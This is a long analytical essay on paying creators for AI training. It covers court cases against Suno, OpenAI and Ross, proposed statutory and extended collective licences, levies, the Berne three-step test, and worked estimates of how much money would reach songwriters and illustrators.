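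Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in the United States in September 2026, even though Suno had settled with another major label and become its partner. This shows that a settlement with one owner does little for the others.

### American fair use after Thomson Reuters

In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for the AI developers in *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta* on whether the training itself was fair use. Neither group of authors had shown outputs that reproduced substantial parts of their books. The *Bartz* judge said those authors would have "a different case" if they had. This gives creators a strong reason to look for memorization before they sue, as GEMA did.

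Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued the AI start-up Ross Intelligence in 2020. Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court decisions, to build a competing search tool. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a 2025 decision that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026).

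At the end of September, the judges' 32-page opinion was still under seal, and they had given the parties ten days to propose redactions. Once public, it will bind the federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not those in California, or in Massachusetts, where Universal and Sony are suing Suno. Ross's search tool did not generate new text, and it competed directly with the service whose material Ross had copied, so a court could accept the ruling and still hold that training a general chatbot on novels is fair use.

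The Thomson Reuters ruling can still affect negotiations. Suppose a developer would lose $500 million if a court rejected its fair use defence. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of that, it should be willing to pay up to $100 million to settle. If the ruling raises its estimate to 40%, it should be willing to pay up to $200 million. Many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, so copyright owners can often sue them there, although a judge may transfer the case.

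A developer that lost on fair use would not necessarily have to remove works from its models. The judge in *Kadrey* rejected the idea that such a loss would stop language model development, and said developers would have to pay for licences instead. He expected the same outcome that GEMA wants, in which rightsholders use their right to refuse mainly to negotiate a price.

Ross closed its service in 2021, four years before any court rejected its fair use defence, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. A small company may therefore withdraw a product because it can't afford a lawsuit, while a large one can keep its models running through years of appeals.

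| Case or deal | Paid | Future use stopped | Model changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. Suno* (not final) | Damages owed for four songs, amount not set | Yes, for six songs unless GEMA consents | Suno may not store the songs in a model in Germany or offer such a model there; no order to retrain |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (under appeal) | Damages owed, amount not set | Yes, for nine lyrics unless licensed | Storing the lyrics in the model infringes copyright; no order to retrain |
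| *Getty v. Stability AI* (appeal allowed) | Nothing for copyright | No | No |
| *Like Company v. Google* | Pending in August 2026 | Pending | Pending |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books | No, but Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files | No |
| Warner–Suno | Not disclosed | No, Warner licensed it | Suno promised to retire its existing models; two older versions were still active according to the July 2026 judgment |
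| Universal–Udio | Not disclosed | No, Universal licensed it | New licensed service promised; existing one kept in the meantime with filters and no downloads |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Damages not yet decided | Ross had already closed | Ross closed its service in 2021, before any ruling on fair use |

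## Could the law require payment and end the right to refuse?

GEMA could ask for a ban on Suno because German law lets copyright owners refuse. A legislature could replace that power with a right to payment. An Indian government committee proposed this in December 2025, and some European scholars and campaigners want something similar. Such a law would cover far more works than any voluntary licence, but a songwriter could not legally object to AI training on her ballad. The law might also conflict with an international copyright treaty. Extended collective licensing keeps the right to refuse, but an EU exception leaves it with a strange and possibly very small role.

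### Why pay without asking?

A statutory licence would cover every work from the day it took effect. No co-owner could hold up the use of a song, whereas under a voluntary licence one co-owner can keep it out by not joining.

The licence would also save the cost of bargaining. Suppose a dataset contains works belonging to 10 million owners, and finding and dealing with each of them costs €20. The developer would spend €200 million before paying any royalties. It would avoid nearly all of that cost by making one payment to a fund, although the fund would still have to divide the money.

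A songwriter who has never heard of AI licensing would gain too, because the law would entitle her to payment without requiring her to join anything. Wolters Kluwer points out that under the EU's exception for text and data mining (TDM), creators can currently only exclude their works or let them be used without payment.

In 2024, the copyright scholars Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia proposed a law that would let developers train generative models without permission and, in return, give the people who made the works a statutory right to remuneration. Paying creators directly matters because many of them have signed their rights over to publishers or record companies. Ordinary licence fees go to whoever holds the rights, according to a University of Amsterdam paper described by Rijo (2026) in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. A statute could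 reserve a share for authors and performers that no contract could take away.

But somebody would still have to find the creators who never registered, and each payment could be tiny. If a levy raised €100 million a year for music, and a society divided it equally among the 53 million works in the Mechanical Licensing Collective's database, each work would earn about €1.89 before costs. Tracing an unknown songwriter would cost more than that, so her share would probably go to other creators or a general fund, even though the law entitled her to it.

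### Charging for training or for outputs

A charge on training is due before a model has earned anything, and a developer might avoid it by training in another country. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed charging for outputs instead. Companies whose AI systems produce literary and artistic works would pay a levy, because those works can replace human ones. Collecting societies could use the money to support human creators in general, so nobody would need to estimate which song influenced which output. But our songwriter might receive no more than someone whose songs the developer never used.

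Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from a European digital policy group, proposes a levy for the use of publicly available content in AI training. Any company that provided commercial access to a model trained on such content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that business into a single EU fund, wherever it had trained the model. At a rate of 2%, for example, a company with €500 million of such revenue would owe €10 million a year. The levy would not apply to researchers, or to models released under an open-source licence until somebody sold access to them.

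In exchange, creators would lose the right to opt publicly available works out of training. They could keep a work out only by placing it behind a paywall or other access control, where developers would still need a licence. This suits a scientific publisher much better than our songwriter, who needs people to hear her ballad and can't put a paywall around the dozens of websites that print its lyrics. The illustrator could take the sample pages of her fox books offline, but new readers may find her through those pages.

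AI companies have good reason to like this bargain because a low fixed percentage may cost less than lawsuits and removes the risk of a ban. The French developer Mistral called for a European content levy earlier in 2026, and Open Future consulted the company while preparing the proposal.

Some of the fund would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters, which also supply much of the material that models train on. Most would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) suggests a levy to support open information without creating a right to remuneration. That might be a sensible way to fund Wikipedia or a national archive, but it would not pay the illustrator for her pictures.

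### India's mandatory licence and Brazil's opt-out

India's proposal comes from a working paper subtitled "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment". Developers could train on any work they had accessed lawfully but would have to pay statutory royalties, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026) reports that a government-appointed committee would set the rates and courts could review them. Developers would pay only after launching a product commercially, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*.

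The eight-member committee behind the paper rejected both the free exception that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licences that creators wanted, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

The committee also decided against an opt-out. LawChakra's *AI Training on Copyrighted Content Must Be Paid For* gives several reasons. Small creators may not know they can opt out, may have little bargaining power, and may be unable to tell whether a company is still using their work. Developers would also have less varied data if many creators opted out.

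The points about small creators are sound, but they show only that an opt-out isn't enough to protect those creators. A law could pay everyone by default and still let those who object withdraw. The committee can justify denying everyone that choice only with its argument about data, whose strength depends on how many people would withdraw and whose works they would take with them. If 2% of songwriters withdrew, a developer would hardly notice, unless those songwriters had written most of the recorded music in a particular language.

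*An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (Scaria, 2026) examines the Indian plan. The question in its title is fair, because the less a payment depends on which works a developer used, the more it resembles a tax rather than the price of a particular songwriter's work.

The plan has stalled. The government extended its consultation to 6 February 2026 and expected a second working paper that month. By October the paper had still not appeared and the committee had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

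In *ANI v. OpenAI*, a news agency's lawsuit over ChatGPT, the Delhi High Court took a different view from the working paper. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the ruling the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court thought an injunction would hurt Indian AI development and millions of users, and that training would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. The second concern doesn't apply to the committee's plan, because a single mandatory licence would replace the separate ones.

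Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would make companies pay for protected works they used to develop commercial AI systems, but would also let owners forbid the use. The bill then went to the lower house. Owners could negotiate alone or through a collecting society. A Brazilian songwriter could still refuse future training, while an Indian songwriter would lose that right.

### The three-step test

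Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets these countries allow copying without the author's consent only in "certain special cases", and only if the copying doesn't conflict with a normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Lawyers call these three conditions the three-step test. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, contains a similar test that governments can enforce against one another.

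The United States failed the "special cases" condition in 2000. American law had exempted most bars and restaurants, and nearly half of shops, from paying for music they played from radio and television. A WTO panel held that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow, and that this one covered too many businesses. A licence to train on almost any published work looks vulnerable to the same criticism. But Wolters Kluwer notes that exceptions for private copying also affect very many works and have survived, so a court may care more about how precisely a law defines the permitted use. A law that allows "copying to train generative models, with payment by whoever sells access to them" would be more likely to meet the condition than one that allows "any use in AI".

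The next condition, about normal exploitation, is that the law must not take away an important way for owners to earn money from a work. Senftleben argues that the test should apply to individual works. Since a training set contains millions of them, the income from any one is probably too small to matter much. At €1.89 a year, our songwriter would lose little if a statute replaced her chance to negotiate.

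Training income is small partly because most developers have not been paying, which weakens that argument. If licences like STIM's became an ordinary source of income, a statutory licence that replaced them would conflict more clearly with normal exploitation. Looking at single works also understates what a publisher loses when it can no longer refuse to license a whole catalogue.

A licence that also covered AI outputs would have more trouble passing the test, since a generated song can compete with the songs used to train the generator. Limiting the licence to copying for training would avoid this problem, but a developer could still be sued if its model reproduced the ballad's lyrics for a customer. According to Wolters Kluwer, a licence narrow enough to pass the test might not give developers enough legal certainty, while a broader one might fail.

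The dilemma seems manageable. The Munich court treated memorized songs in a model's weights as copies, so a law that covered only copying could expressly permit those copies. Developers would then have to prevent infringing outputs, for which they already have filters, but they wouldn't have to remove the songs from the weights. That would help Suno, but a songwriter who wanted her song removed from its model would be worse off than she is under the Munich judgment.

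The last condition is that the law must not unreasonably prejudice authors' legitimate interests. Compensation can make an otherwise unreasonable loss reasonable. In Senftleben's view, even a broad exception may pass if the payment is adequate and authors can still opt out. India's plan would pay authors but would not let them opt out.

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, applied the test to the EU's TDM exception in *Like Company v. Google*. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), he concluded on 3 November that the exception meets all three conditions when developers use it to train language models, even though the exception pays creators nothing. But it lets creators opt out of commercial training, so his conclusion doesn't show that a law without an opt-out would pass, even if it paid them. He also regarded the training questions as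 hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and warned that some of his views on such matters were provisional. The court has not yet ruled.

Other scholars disagree with him. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, an academic analysis of the same case, considers the exception incompatible with the test when developers use it for generative AI.

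A country outside the EU might argue that the Berne test doesn't apply to some training copies. Axhamn explains that the convention doesn't clearly cover temporary copies, such as those in a computer's working memory. At a diplomatic conference in 1996, the European Communities wanted to include temporary copies and the United States objected. The governments settled on a statement that storing a work digitally is a reproduction, but they didn't define "storing". The EU then included temporary copies in its own law. The argument would be of limited use to India, because developers usually store their datasets as well as loading them into memory.

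### Can the law take away the veto if it pays enough?

Wolters Kluwer's strongest objection to statutory licensing is that preventing authors from refusing uses they find objectionable may be disproportionate, however much they are paid. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property as a form of property. Lawmakers can restrict it for a good reason, but a court may ask whether a milder restriction would have worked.

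An opt-out licence is the obvious milder alternative to a mandatory one, since it would also pay creators who do nothing but would let those who object leave. Defenders of a mandatory licence would have to show that opt-outs would remove enough important works to defeat the licence's purpose. They might be able to show this for music, where three large companies control much of the repertoire and could withdraw it to force up the price. It would be harder to show that one illustrator's refusal threatened the scheme, so a law might deny the opt-out to large companies but allow it for individuals.

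Supporters of a mandatory licence can reply that Europe has accepted this kind of loss for decades. Many countries there let people copy music for private use and put a levy on blank discs, phones or other devices. Collecting societies divide the money, and a songwriter can't forbid the copying. The American licence for cover songs also replaced the right to refuse with a royalty.

Private-copying levies show that payment can sometimes replace the right to refuse. Legislators accepted those levies largely because nobody could stop people from copying recordings at home without searching their houses. AI developers, however, are identifiable companies that keep records of their datasets and sell products that may compete with the songwriter. Private copying is therefore a better precedent for paying creators when refusal is unenforceable than for taking away a right to refuse that a court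 could enforce, as the Munich court did against Suno.

On 19 November 2026, Szpunar gave another opinion, on a Belgian law under which authors and performers who have signed away their exclusive rights keep a claim to payment from streaming services and content-sharing platforms. They can't give up the claim, and collecting societies collect the money. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he thought that EU law in principle allows a country to separate the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it. But owners must still be able to permit the use for free, and press publishers must still be able to refuse it.

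The case is not about AI training, and this opinion doesn't bind the judges either. Still, it suggests that a payment right for creators would be easier to defend legally if it were added to the right to refuse than if it replaced it. The requirement that owners be able to give permission for free could also be a problem for Open Future's proposal, under which the payment claim can't be waived. An illustrator who wanted to let anyone, including AI companies, use her pictures for free might object to a law that made the companies pay anyway.

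### Licences that extend to non-members

Extended collective licensing, which covers non-members unless they opt out, is meant to cover most of what a statutory licence would while keeping the right to refuse. Axhamn considers whether this model, long familiar in the Nordic countries, could clear the rights for machine learning, and notes that competition law may be an obstacle. Under an extended licence, one seller represents even more owners than ASCAP did with its blanket licence.

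Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states extend collective licences to rights holders who haven't joined the licensing organisation, where getting permission from each owner is "typically onerous and impractical". That describes AI training well. These rights holders must be able to exclude their works easily and at any time, but the directive doesn't specify what exclusion means for a model already trained on the work.

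Spain faced this problem when it became the first EU country to attempt an extended licence for generative AI. In November 2024 the government published a draft decree that would have required developers to "cease using" opted-out works within ten working days. Wolters Kluwer points out that the draft didn't say how this would work for models already on the market.

A developer could delete the ballad from a stored dataset within ten working days and keep it out of the next training run. Removing its effects from existing weights could require retraining the model, which would cost about $300,000 even for Stable Diffusion v2, an old and fairly small image model. If objections kept arriving and the developer retrained every two weeks to meet the deadline, it would spend about $7.8 million a year on that model alone. A Spanish court might well have concluded that "using" a work meant copying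 it, which would have allowed the old model to stay in service.

Spain withdrew the draft two months later, after authors' organisations strongly opposed it. This is some evidence that creators don't consider an opt-out equivalent to being asked, even when the scheme would pay them.

Article 12 licences also apply only within one country. A Spanish licence would not have permitted copying in Germany, so a developer training on works from across Europe might need up to 27 national licences. A developer that already had a direct licence from a publisher might also have to pay for the same works again unless the law provided for a deduction.

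### When the exception leaves nothing to license

The text and data mining (TDM) exception comes from EU law, so a member state can't require developers to buy a licence for something the exception already allows. Wolters Kluwer concludes that a national extended licence can operate only where owners have validly opted out of the exception.

Suppose our songwriter belongs to no society, a developer has lawful access to her ballad, and the exception covers generative training. Her choices would have these results:

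| What the songwriter does | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Train on the ballad for free |
| Opts out of the TDM exception only | Train on it under the extended licence, and pay |
| Opts out of both the exception and the extended licence | Not train on it without her permission |

An extended licence is supposed to help people who take no action, but it could collect nothing for them. It would apply instead to people who had already told AI companies not to use their work, and they would have to object a second time to stay out of it. The EU could fix this by changing the directive so that the licence replaced the exception, but no single country can.

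This makes the scope of the exception commercially important. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarizes Szpunar's view that the exception permits training as a general rule. He was stricter about chatbots that retrieve news articles to answer questions, which he said may infringe publishers' rights if they get around a paywall or if their answers copy an article's form of expression so closely that readers no longer need the original. If the judges agree with him, collecting societies may find retrieval easier to license than training. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test)* (2025) argues that the exceptions don't allow all unlicensed AI development, and the Munich court's reasoning in the Suno case was also much narrower.

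In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's finance ministry, asks whether Nordic collecting societies should sell licences for uses that the exception clearly covers, and whether doing so complies with the EU's 2014 directive on collective management, which requires them to negotiate in good faith. She finds it obvious that nobody needs permission for such uses. But she accepts that the scope of the exception remains uncertain for generative AI, and that developers need permission to include protected works in AI outputs.

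The answer probably depends on the customer. A research institute that mines articles for scientific research has its own exception, which owners can't opt out of, so a society that charged for this copying would be selling the institute permission it doesn't need. A commercial developer does need a licence if the society has validly opted its members' works out. Where the law is unclear, the developer may also reasonably pay to avoid a lawsuit. A society could deal with Still's concern by stating which uses it believes need permission and charging only for those.

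### What lawmakers and regulators want

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI, in which it asks the European Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences in each sector. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the version put to the full Parliament, insists that developers respect a refusal to allow training. It also opposes giving AI companies a global licence in return for a flat-rate payment, an arrangement close to a simple levy.

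The report protects the veto less where developers have already used the works. It asks the Commission to look for a way to pay owners immediately for past uses, so a songwriter would be paid for a model she never agreed to. It does not ask developers to make existing models unlearn anything, but it would bar any model from the EU market if its developer had not complied with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. Taken literally, this ban would be a far stronger remedy than any collecting society's licence offers, though a government would find it much harder to enforce against a widely used model.

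The Commission has since consulted the public on copyright reform. In its call for evidence, quoted by Open Future, it said it wanted to improve creators' pay while making it easier for AI companies to get access to protected works. Open Future observes that these aims conflict, because stronger opt-outs restrict access and broader exceptions leave creators unpaid. A statutory licence would serve both aims, but it would end the right to refuse, which Parliament wants to protect.

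In 2025, the US Copyright Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. It thought Congress should consider a targeted remedy, such as extended collective licensing, if the market failed for particular kinds of work. It was wary of compulsory licences, partly because rates and terms fixed by law are hard to undo once an industry depends on them.

That caution makes sense while voluntary deals are still appearing, but it is risky for American creators. If the courts decide that training is generally fair use, a songwriter will have no right to refuse or to be paid, and developers will have little reason to support a law that makes them pay. She might get better terms from Congress while developers still fear losing in court. A German songwriter has much more to lose from the same law because her society can already obtain a ban.

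## Would payment answer creators' objections?

If a legislature replaced the right to refuse with a right to payment, a songwriter who objected only to an AI company's unpaid use of her ballad would lose little. But other songwriters may object that generated songs compete with theirs, that a model can imitate their recognizable styles, or that their music has contributed to something they find repugnant. Some may not want to take part in AI training at any price. Payment can settle a complaint about unpaid use if enough of it reaches the songwriter, and it could make up for some lost income. It does much less for someone who objects to what people do with the model or to the model's existence.

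### Most songwriters want payment and a choice

PRS for Music, the British society, published a survey of more than 2,630 of its members in January 2026. Harteam Moore (2026), in *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*, reports that 93% believed creators deserve compensation if their music is used for AI-generated content. More than nine in ten wanted to decide whether their music can be used to train AI tools. These figures imply that at least 83% of respondents held both views. The survey also found that 79% worried about competition from AI-generated music and 76% agreed that AI could harm creators' livelihoods.

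PRS represents more than 180,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, according to PRS for Music's *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music*, so about 1.5% of them took part. A random sample of that size would usually be accurate to within about one percentage point on the question about pay, but worried members may have been more likely to respond. If members who want compensation were three times as likely to answer as those who don't, a true figure of 82%, still a large majority, would show up as 93%. The survey covers people in the music business, so it doesn't measure what illustrators or novelists want.

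It also doesn't show how many songwriters would refuse. Those who want the choice may well say yes, and PRS didn't report asking members whether they would give up that choice for a particular sum, as a statutory licence would require.

In June 2026 a group of organizations asked for both consent and payment in an open letter aimed mainly at record companies and music publishers. Music Week counted 29 signatories, and Complete Music Update counted 31 in *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026). The organizer, the European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA), lists more than 35 in *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*. More than half of the signatories are managers' associations, and managers have their own reasons to care about pay because they usually earn a share of their clients' income. But the Ivors Academy and Songwriters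 of North America, which represent songwriters, also signed.

The signatories object that labels and publishers are opting creators in to AI uses by default, and that new contracts include AI rights as a standard condition of signing. They want creators to give active and specific consent, and to be able to refuse without penalty. They also want to know what percentage of the money the creator, the label and the AI company each get. They reject permanent rights and want creators to know how long a permission lasts and how to withdraw it, but they don't ask AI companies to remove anything from existing models.

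The trade body for record companies, IFPI, replied that the major labels had sued infringers and developed licences to protect artists and songwriters. Complete Music Update points out that this doesn't answer whether labels can opt their artists in. The majors have said they will get consent for AI voice clones and remixes, but not for training in general. Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that Universal does let artists opt in or out of AI training. The two accounts may be compatible if Universal offers this choice only for particular services, such as the one Udio is building around artists who opt in.

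### How much money would there be?

The music generator Suno had $300 million in annual recurring revenue in February 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. If Suno paid 30% of that, the rate GEMA asks for, songwriters and their publishers would share $90 million a year.

CISAC's member societies represent more than five million creators, according to its *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025). If $90 million were divided equally among five million creators, each would receive $18 before the societies deducted their costs.

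Nearly every number in this calculation is open to challenge. Recurring revenue is current subscription income projected over a whole year. The Next Web's *Suno raises at a $5.4bn valuation* puts Suno's 2025 revenue at about $150 million, which would halve the payment to $9. GEMA's rate applies to net income, which is usually lower than revenue, and no AI company is known to have accepted it. But the payment could also be higher. CISAC's five million include writers, film-makers and visual artists, and if only a million of them wrote music, each would get $90. Other music generators would also pay, and Suno is growing fast, since its recurring revenue was $200 million three months earlier.

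The French society SACEM distributed €1.50 billion to 663,000 artists and publishers in 2025, according to Creative Industries News' *SGAE and KODA/IFPI Denmark new reports confirm risks to rights holders’ income*. That is an average of about €2,260 each, so $18 would add less than 1%.

But royalties are rarely divided equally. The table uses hypothetical shares to show what would happen if the best-paid 1% of the five million creators, or 50,000 people, received a larger share of the $90 million.

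| Share going to the best-paid 1% | Each of those 50,000 creators | Each of the other 4,950,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (equal division) | $18 | $18 |
| 50% | $900 | $9.09 |
| 80% | $1,440 | $3.64 |
| 90% | $1,620 | $1.82 |

Concentrated payments would be meaningful for a few people and nearly worthless for everyone else. Our songwriter might do well if a society used radio play as a proxy and her ballad was still on the radio, but a songwriter with no hits would probably prefer the $18.

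A small payment can still satisfy some creators. Someone who objects to free use may care less about the amount than about making the company recognize that her permission has value. She may also accept a low price now to establish that AI companies must pay, as STIM has argued. And $18 that requires no work from her is better than the nothing she gets from most AI companies today. The argument is much weaker if she has to give up the right to refuse in order to be paid.

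Whether the company pays a single fee or a share of revenue also matters. In June 2026 Suno raised $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to Lazarus (2026). The valuation is 18 times its recurring revenue, which suggests that investors expect it to earn far more later. A songwriter with a percentage of revenue would share in any such growth, but one who had accepted a single fee for training would not.

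### Could the payments replace lost income?

Competition is a separate complaint, because a songwriter can lose work to generated music whether or not the company trained on her songs. The best-known forecast of these losses comes from the consultancy PMP Strategy's study for CISAC. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) puts 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Music Business Worldwide reports the amount as €4 billion ($4.2 billion) a year by then, and €10 billion in total from 2023 to 2028.

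Suno's hypothetical $90 million would cover about 2% of that annual loss. To cover all of it at GEMA's rate, AI music companies would need revenue of $14 billion a year, about 47 times what Suno has now. CISAC expects generative AI services for music, film and television to earn a combined €9 billion in 2028. Even if they paid 30% of this to music creators alone, the €2.7 billion would cover only about two-thirds of the loss.

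These comparisons depend on a forecast with some debatable assumptions. For PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), consultants projected how much societies would collect for music creators by 2028 if generative AI didn't exist. They then estimated what share of each type of income AI music would take, using market data, interviews with about 50 people in the music and audiovisual industries, and workshops with collecting societies. Side-Line's *Generative AI to slash creators’ earnings by €22B by 2028* reports that they expected AI music to take about 20% of streaming revenue and 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which supply background music for videos and broadcasts.

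The societies paid for the study and helped to shape its assumptions, and they benefit if it alarms legislators. The forecast could still be right, and in some ways it may be too low. For music, it counts only the money that societies collect, so it leaves out composers' commission fees and the losses of record companies and publishers. It also counts competition only from music generated entirely by AI, not from musicians who use AI to work faster.

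The 24% loss is also measured against a future without AI, not against what creators earn today. Roberto Neri, who runs the Ivors Academy, said that songwriters and media composers face losing nearly a quarter of their income, according to Complete Music Update, which can be misread as a fall from today's level. If €4 billion is 24% of the total, the consultants expected collections of about €16.7 billion in 2028 without AI, and €12.7 billion with it. Music Week's *CISAC* reports that societies had already collected €12.59 billion for music creators in 2024. The forecast therefore amounts to roughly four years without growth, which would be a real loss after inflation but not a collapse.

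Total collections show no sign of falling so far. CISAC's latest report shows worldwide collections for all kinds of creators up by just over 11%, although Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, attributes much of the increase to a special boost from the American Mechanical Licensing Collective. Growth doesn't refute the forecast, since collections might have grown faster without AI.

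Streaming data is a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues cite a figure from Deezer, a French streaming service, which reported that 44% of newly uploaded tracks were AI-generated. But Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that AI songs account for less than 3% of Deezer's streams, and that Deezer considers most of those streams fraudulent and doesn't pay for them. Genuine listening to AI songs is therefore below 1.5% of streams, far below the 20% of streaming revenue that the consultants expected by 2028. Deezer is only one service, though, and background music could change much faster, because a shop or a video-maker may not care who wrote it.

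If AI music becomes popular, many streaming services would spread the loss widely because they divide royalties by share of streams, much as collecting societies divide a pool by credits. If AI songs took 20% of streams and total royalties stayed the same, a songwriter who used to earn $1,000 would earn $800.

GEMA's proposed charge for later uses of generated music might let songwriters as a group recover most of what they lost in those uses, but some individuals would still lose heavily. A composer of library music who earned $20,000 a year and lost 60% of it would lose $12,000 a year, and an equal share of the training money would replace almost none of that. To compensate him, a collecting society would have to distribute the money according to whose work AI had displaced rather than whose songs the company had used.

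Licensing can also increase the competition that musicians face. In the economic model from *What's a Credit Worth?*, the generator improves as more people license their catalogues, so it competes more strongly with human musicians. If this reduced a songwriter's earnings without a licence from $10,000 to $7,600, the lowest licence fee she would accept would also fall by $2,400. Neither refusing to license her work nor having her ballad removed would prevent this, because she would still have to compete with a model trained on everyone else's music. To limit competition, songwriters would need to act together, perhaps by demanding restrictions on how companies can sell the output.

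### Does the money reach the people who played?

Payment may also reach the record company but not the musicians. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner in New York on 5 June 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*, the union alleges that the companies licensed recordings featuring its members to Suno and Udio "without compensation or credit".

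The union argues that its labour agreement requires labels to notify it and pay the musicians when they put recordings to a "new use", meaning one the agreement doesn't cover, and that AI training is such a use. It believes that thousands of the licensed recordings fall under the agreement. Universal argues that the clause applies only to new uses for which another of the union's agreements already sets a rate. Warner called the lawsuit an improper attempt to influence negotiations over the next labour agreement, in which AI is a central issue.

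Both labels have asked the judge to dismiss the case. The union filed its opposition in September, and the judge was considering the request mid-month, according to Houghton (2026) in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*. If he lets the case continue, the labels may have to disclose their AI contracts and identify every recording they handed over. Outsiders could then learn much more about who received what.

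The case has so far produced allegations but no findings. A Universal spokesperson told PYMNTS that its AI agreements ensure that artists and songwriters are compensated, but the statement leaves open whether session musicians are. Both labels reportedly argue that the existing agreement doesn't require them to pay these musicians and that the parties should bargain over payment. Neither is reported to claim that it has already paid them. This is fairly good evidence that the people on a recording aren't automatically paid when a label licenses it to an AI company.

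The songwriter is better off if her society sells the licence, because a society such as PRS pays her share to her directly. The guitarist who played on her ballad gets no such payment unless he helped to write it, because a society that licenses only compositions does not collect money for performers. A scheme that also covers recordings, as STIM's does, would need separate rules for paying performers.

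### Imitation of a recognizable style

Suppose our illustrator used to receive two $500 commissions a year from people who wanted a picture of their pet in the style of her fox books, and these people now use an image generator. If that income is all she has lost, a payment of $1,000 a year would make up for it. An equal share of a general fund would be far too small, so she would need a payment based on how often people imitated her.

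Zhang and colleagues expect artists with highly identifiable styles to benefit from royalties once attribution is accurate enough to track their contributions. Until then, a service could more easily count the prompts that name an artist and pay a fixed amount for each. But artists would earn nothing when users described their style without naming them, and a famous artist would earn far more than an obscure one with a distinctive style.

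Payment also leaves some of the objections unanswered. An illustrator who has spent twenty years developing a way of drawing may not want to see it in thousands of pictures she considers bad. She may fear that readers will tire of it, or mistake the imitations for her own work. A royalty on each imitation would even pay her for the copying she wants to stop.

She might therefore want a legal right to control her style, but such a right could do a lot of harm to other artists. Illustrators learn by copying people they admire, and others made picture books in ink and pale wash before she did. If she could forbid others to use that look, an older illustrator, or his estate, might be able to forbid her. Songwriters would have the same problem with chord progressions, rhythms and ways of phrasing a line. Nobody could say in advance where one style ended and the next began, so a cautious publisher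 might reject a new book because it looked a little like an established one.

Artists might not keep a right over style, either. EMMA's signatories complain that labels already make AI rights a condition of signing. A large company could demand style rights in the same way, collect them from hundreds of artists, and use them against newcomers who can't afford a lawyer.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could apply only to companies that sell AI-generated imitations, and only when the service advertises the artist's name or accepts it in a prompt. Other illustrators could keep drawing foxes however they liked. The rule would still affect artists who use AI tools, and it wouldn't prevent users from describing the style instead of naming the artist. But blocking a name is easy, and it would stop a company from using an artist's reputation to sell substitutes for her work.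 This seems a better aim for the law than ownership of a style.

### Unwanted association

Most musicians will accept money for some associations they wouldn't otherwise choose. A songwriter may let a bank use her ballad in an advertisement if the fee is high enough, but turn down a cigarette company at any price. Payment can therefore overcome mild dislike but is likely to fail against strong objections, which is why BMI lets songwriters exclude a song from a political campaign's licence.

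Generated music makes the association harder to define. If a campaign's AI-generated rally song sounds so much like our songwriter that people assume she wrote it, the harm resembles the one in the Hayes case, and paying her would not correct that belief. If nobody connects the song with her, it does not harm her reputation. She may still hate knowing that her ballad helped train the model, but one ballad among millions contributed very little to the song, and a judge would probably give this objection less weight.

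Contracts can deal with some of these cases. A society could forbid AI companies to let customers use generated music for political campaigns or pornography, or it could require a separate agreement for those uses, as STIM does for large advertising campaigns. This would protect songwriters who want the money but don't want certain customers. The conditions would be hard to enforce once a customer had downloaded the song.

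### Refusing at any price

Some creators object to generative AI itself. They may think it devalues human work, or they may not want to help build it. For them, a payment can be worse than nothing, because it means they were paid for work that a company took. Returning the money would not remove the work from the training data.

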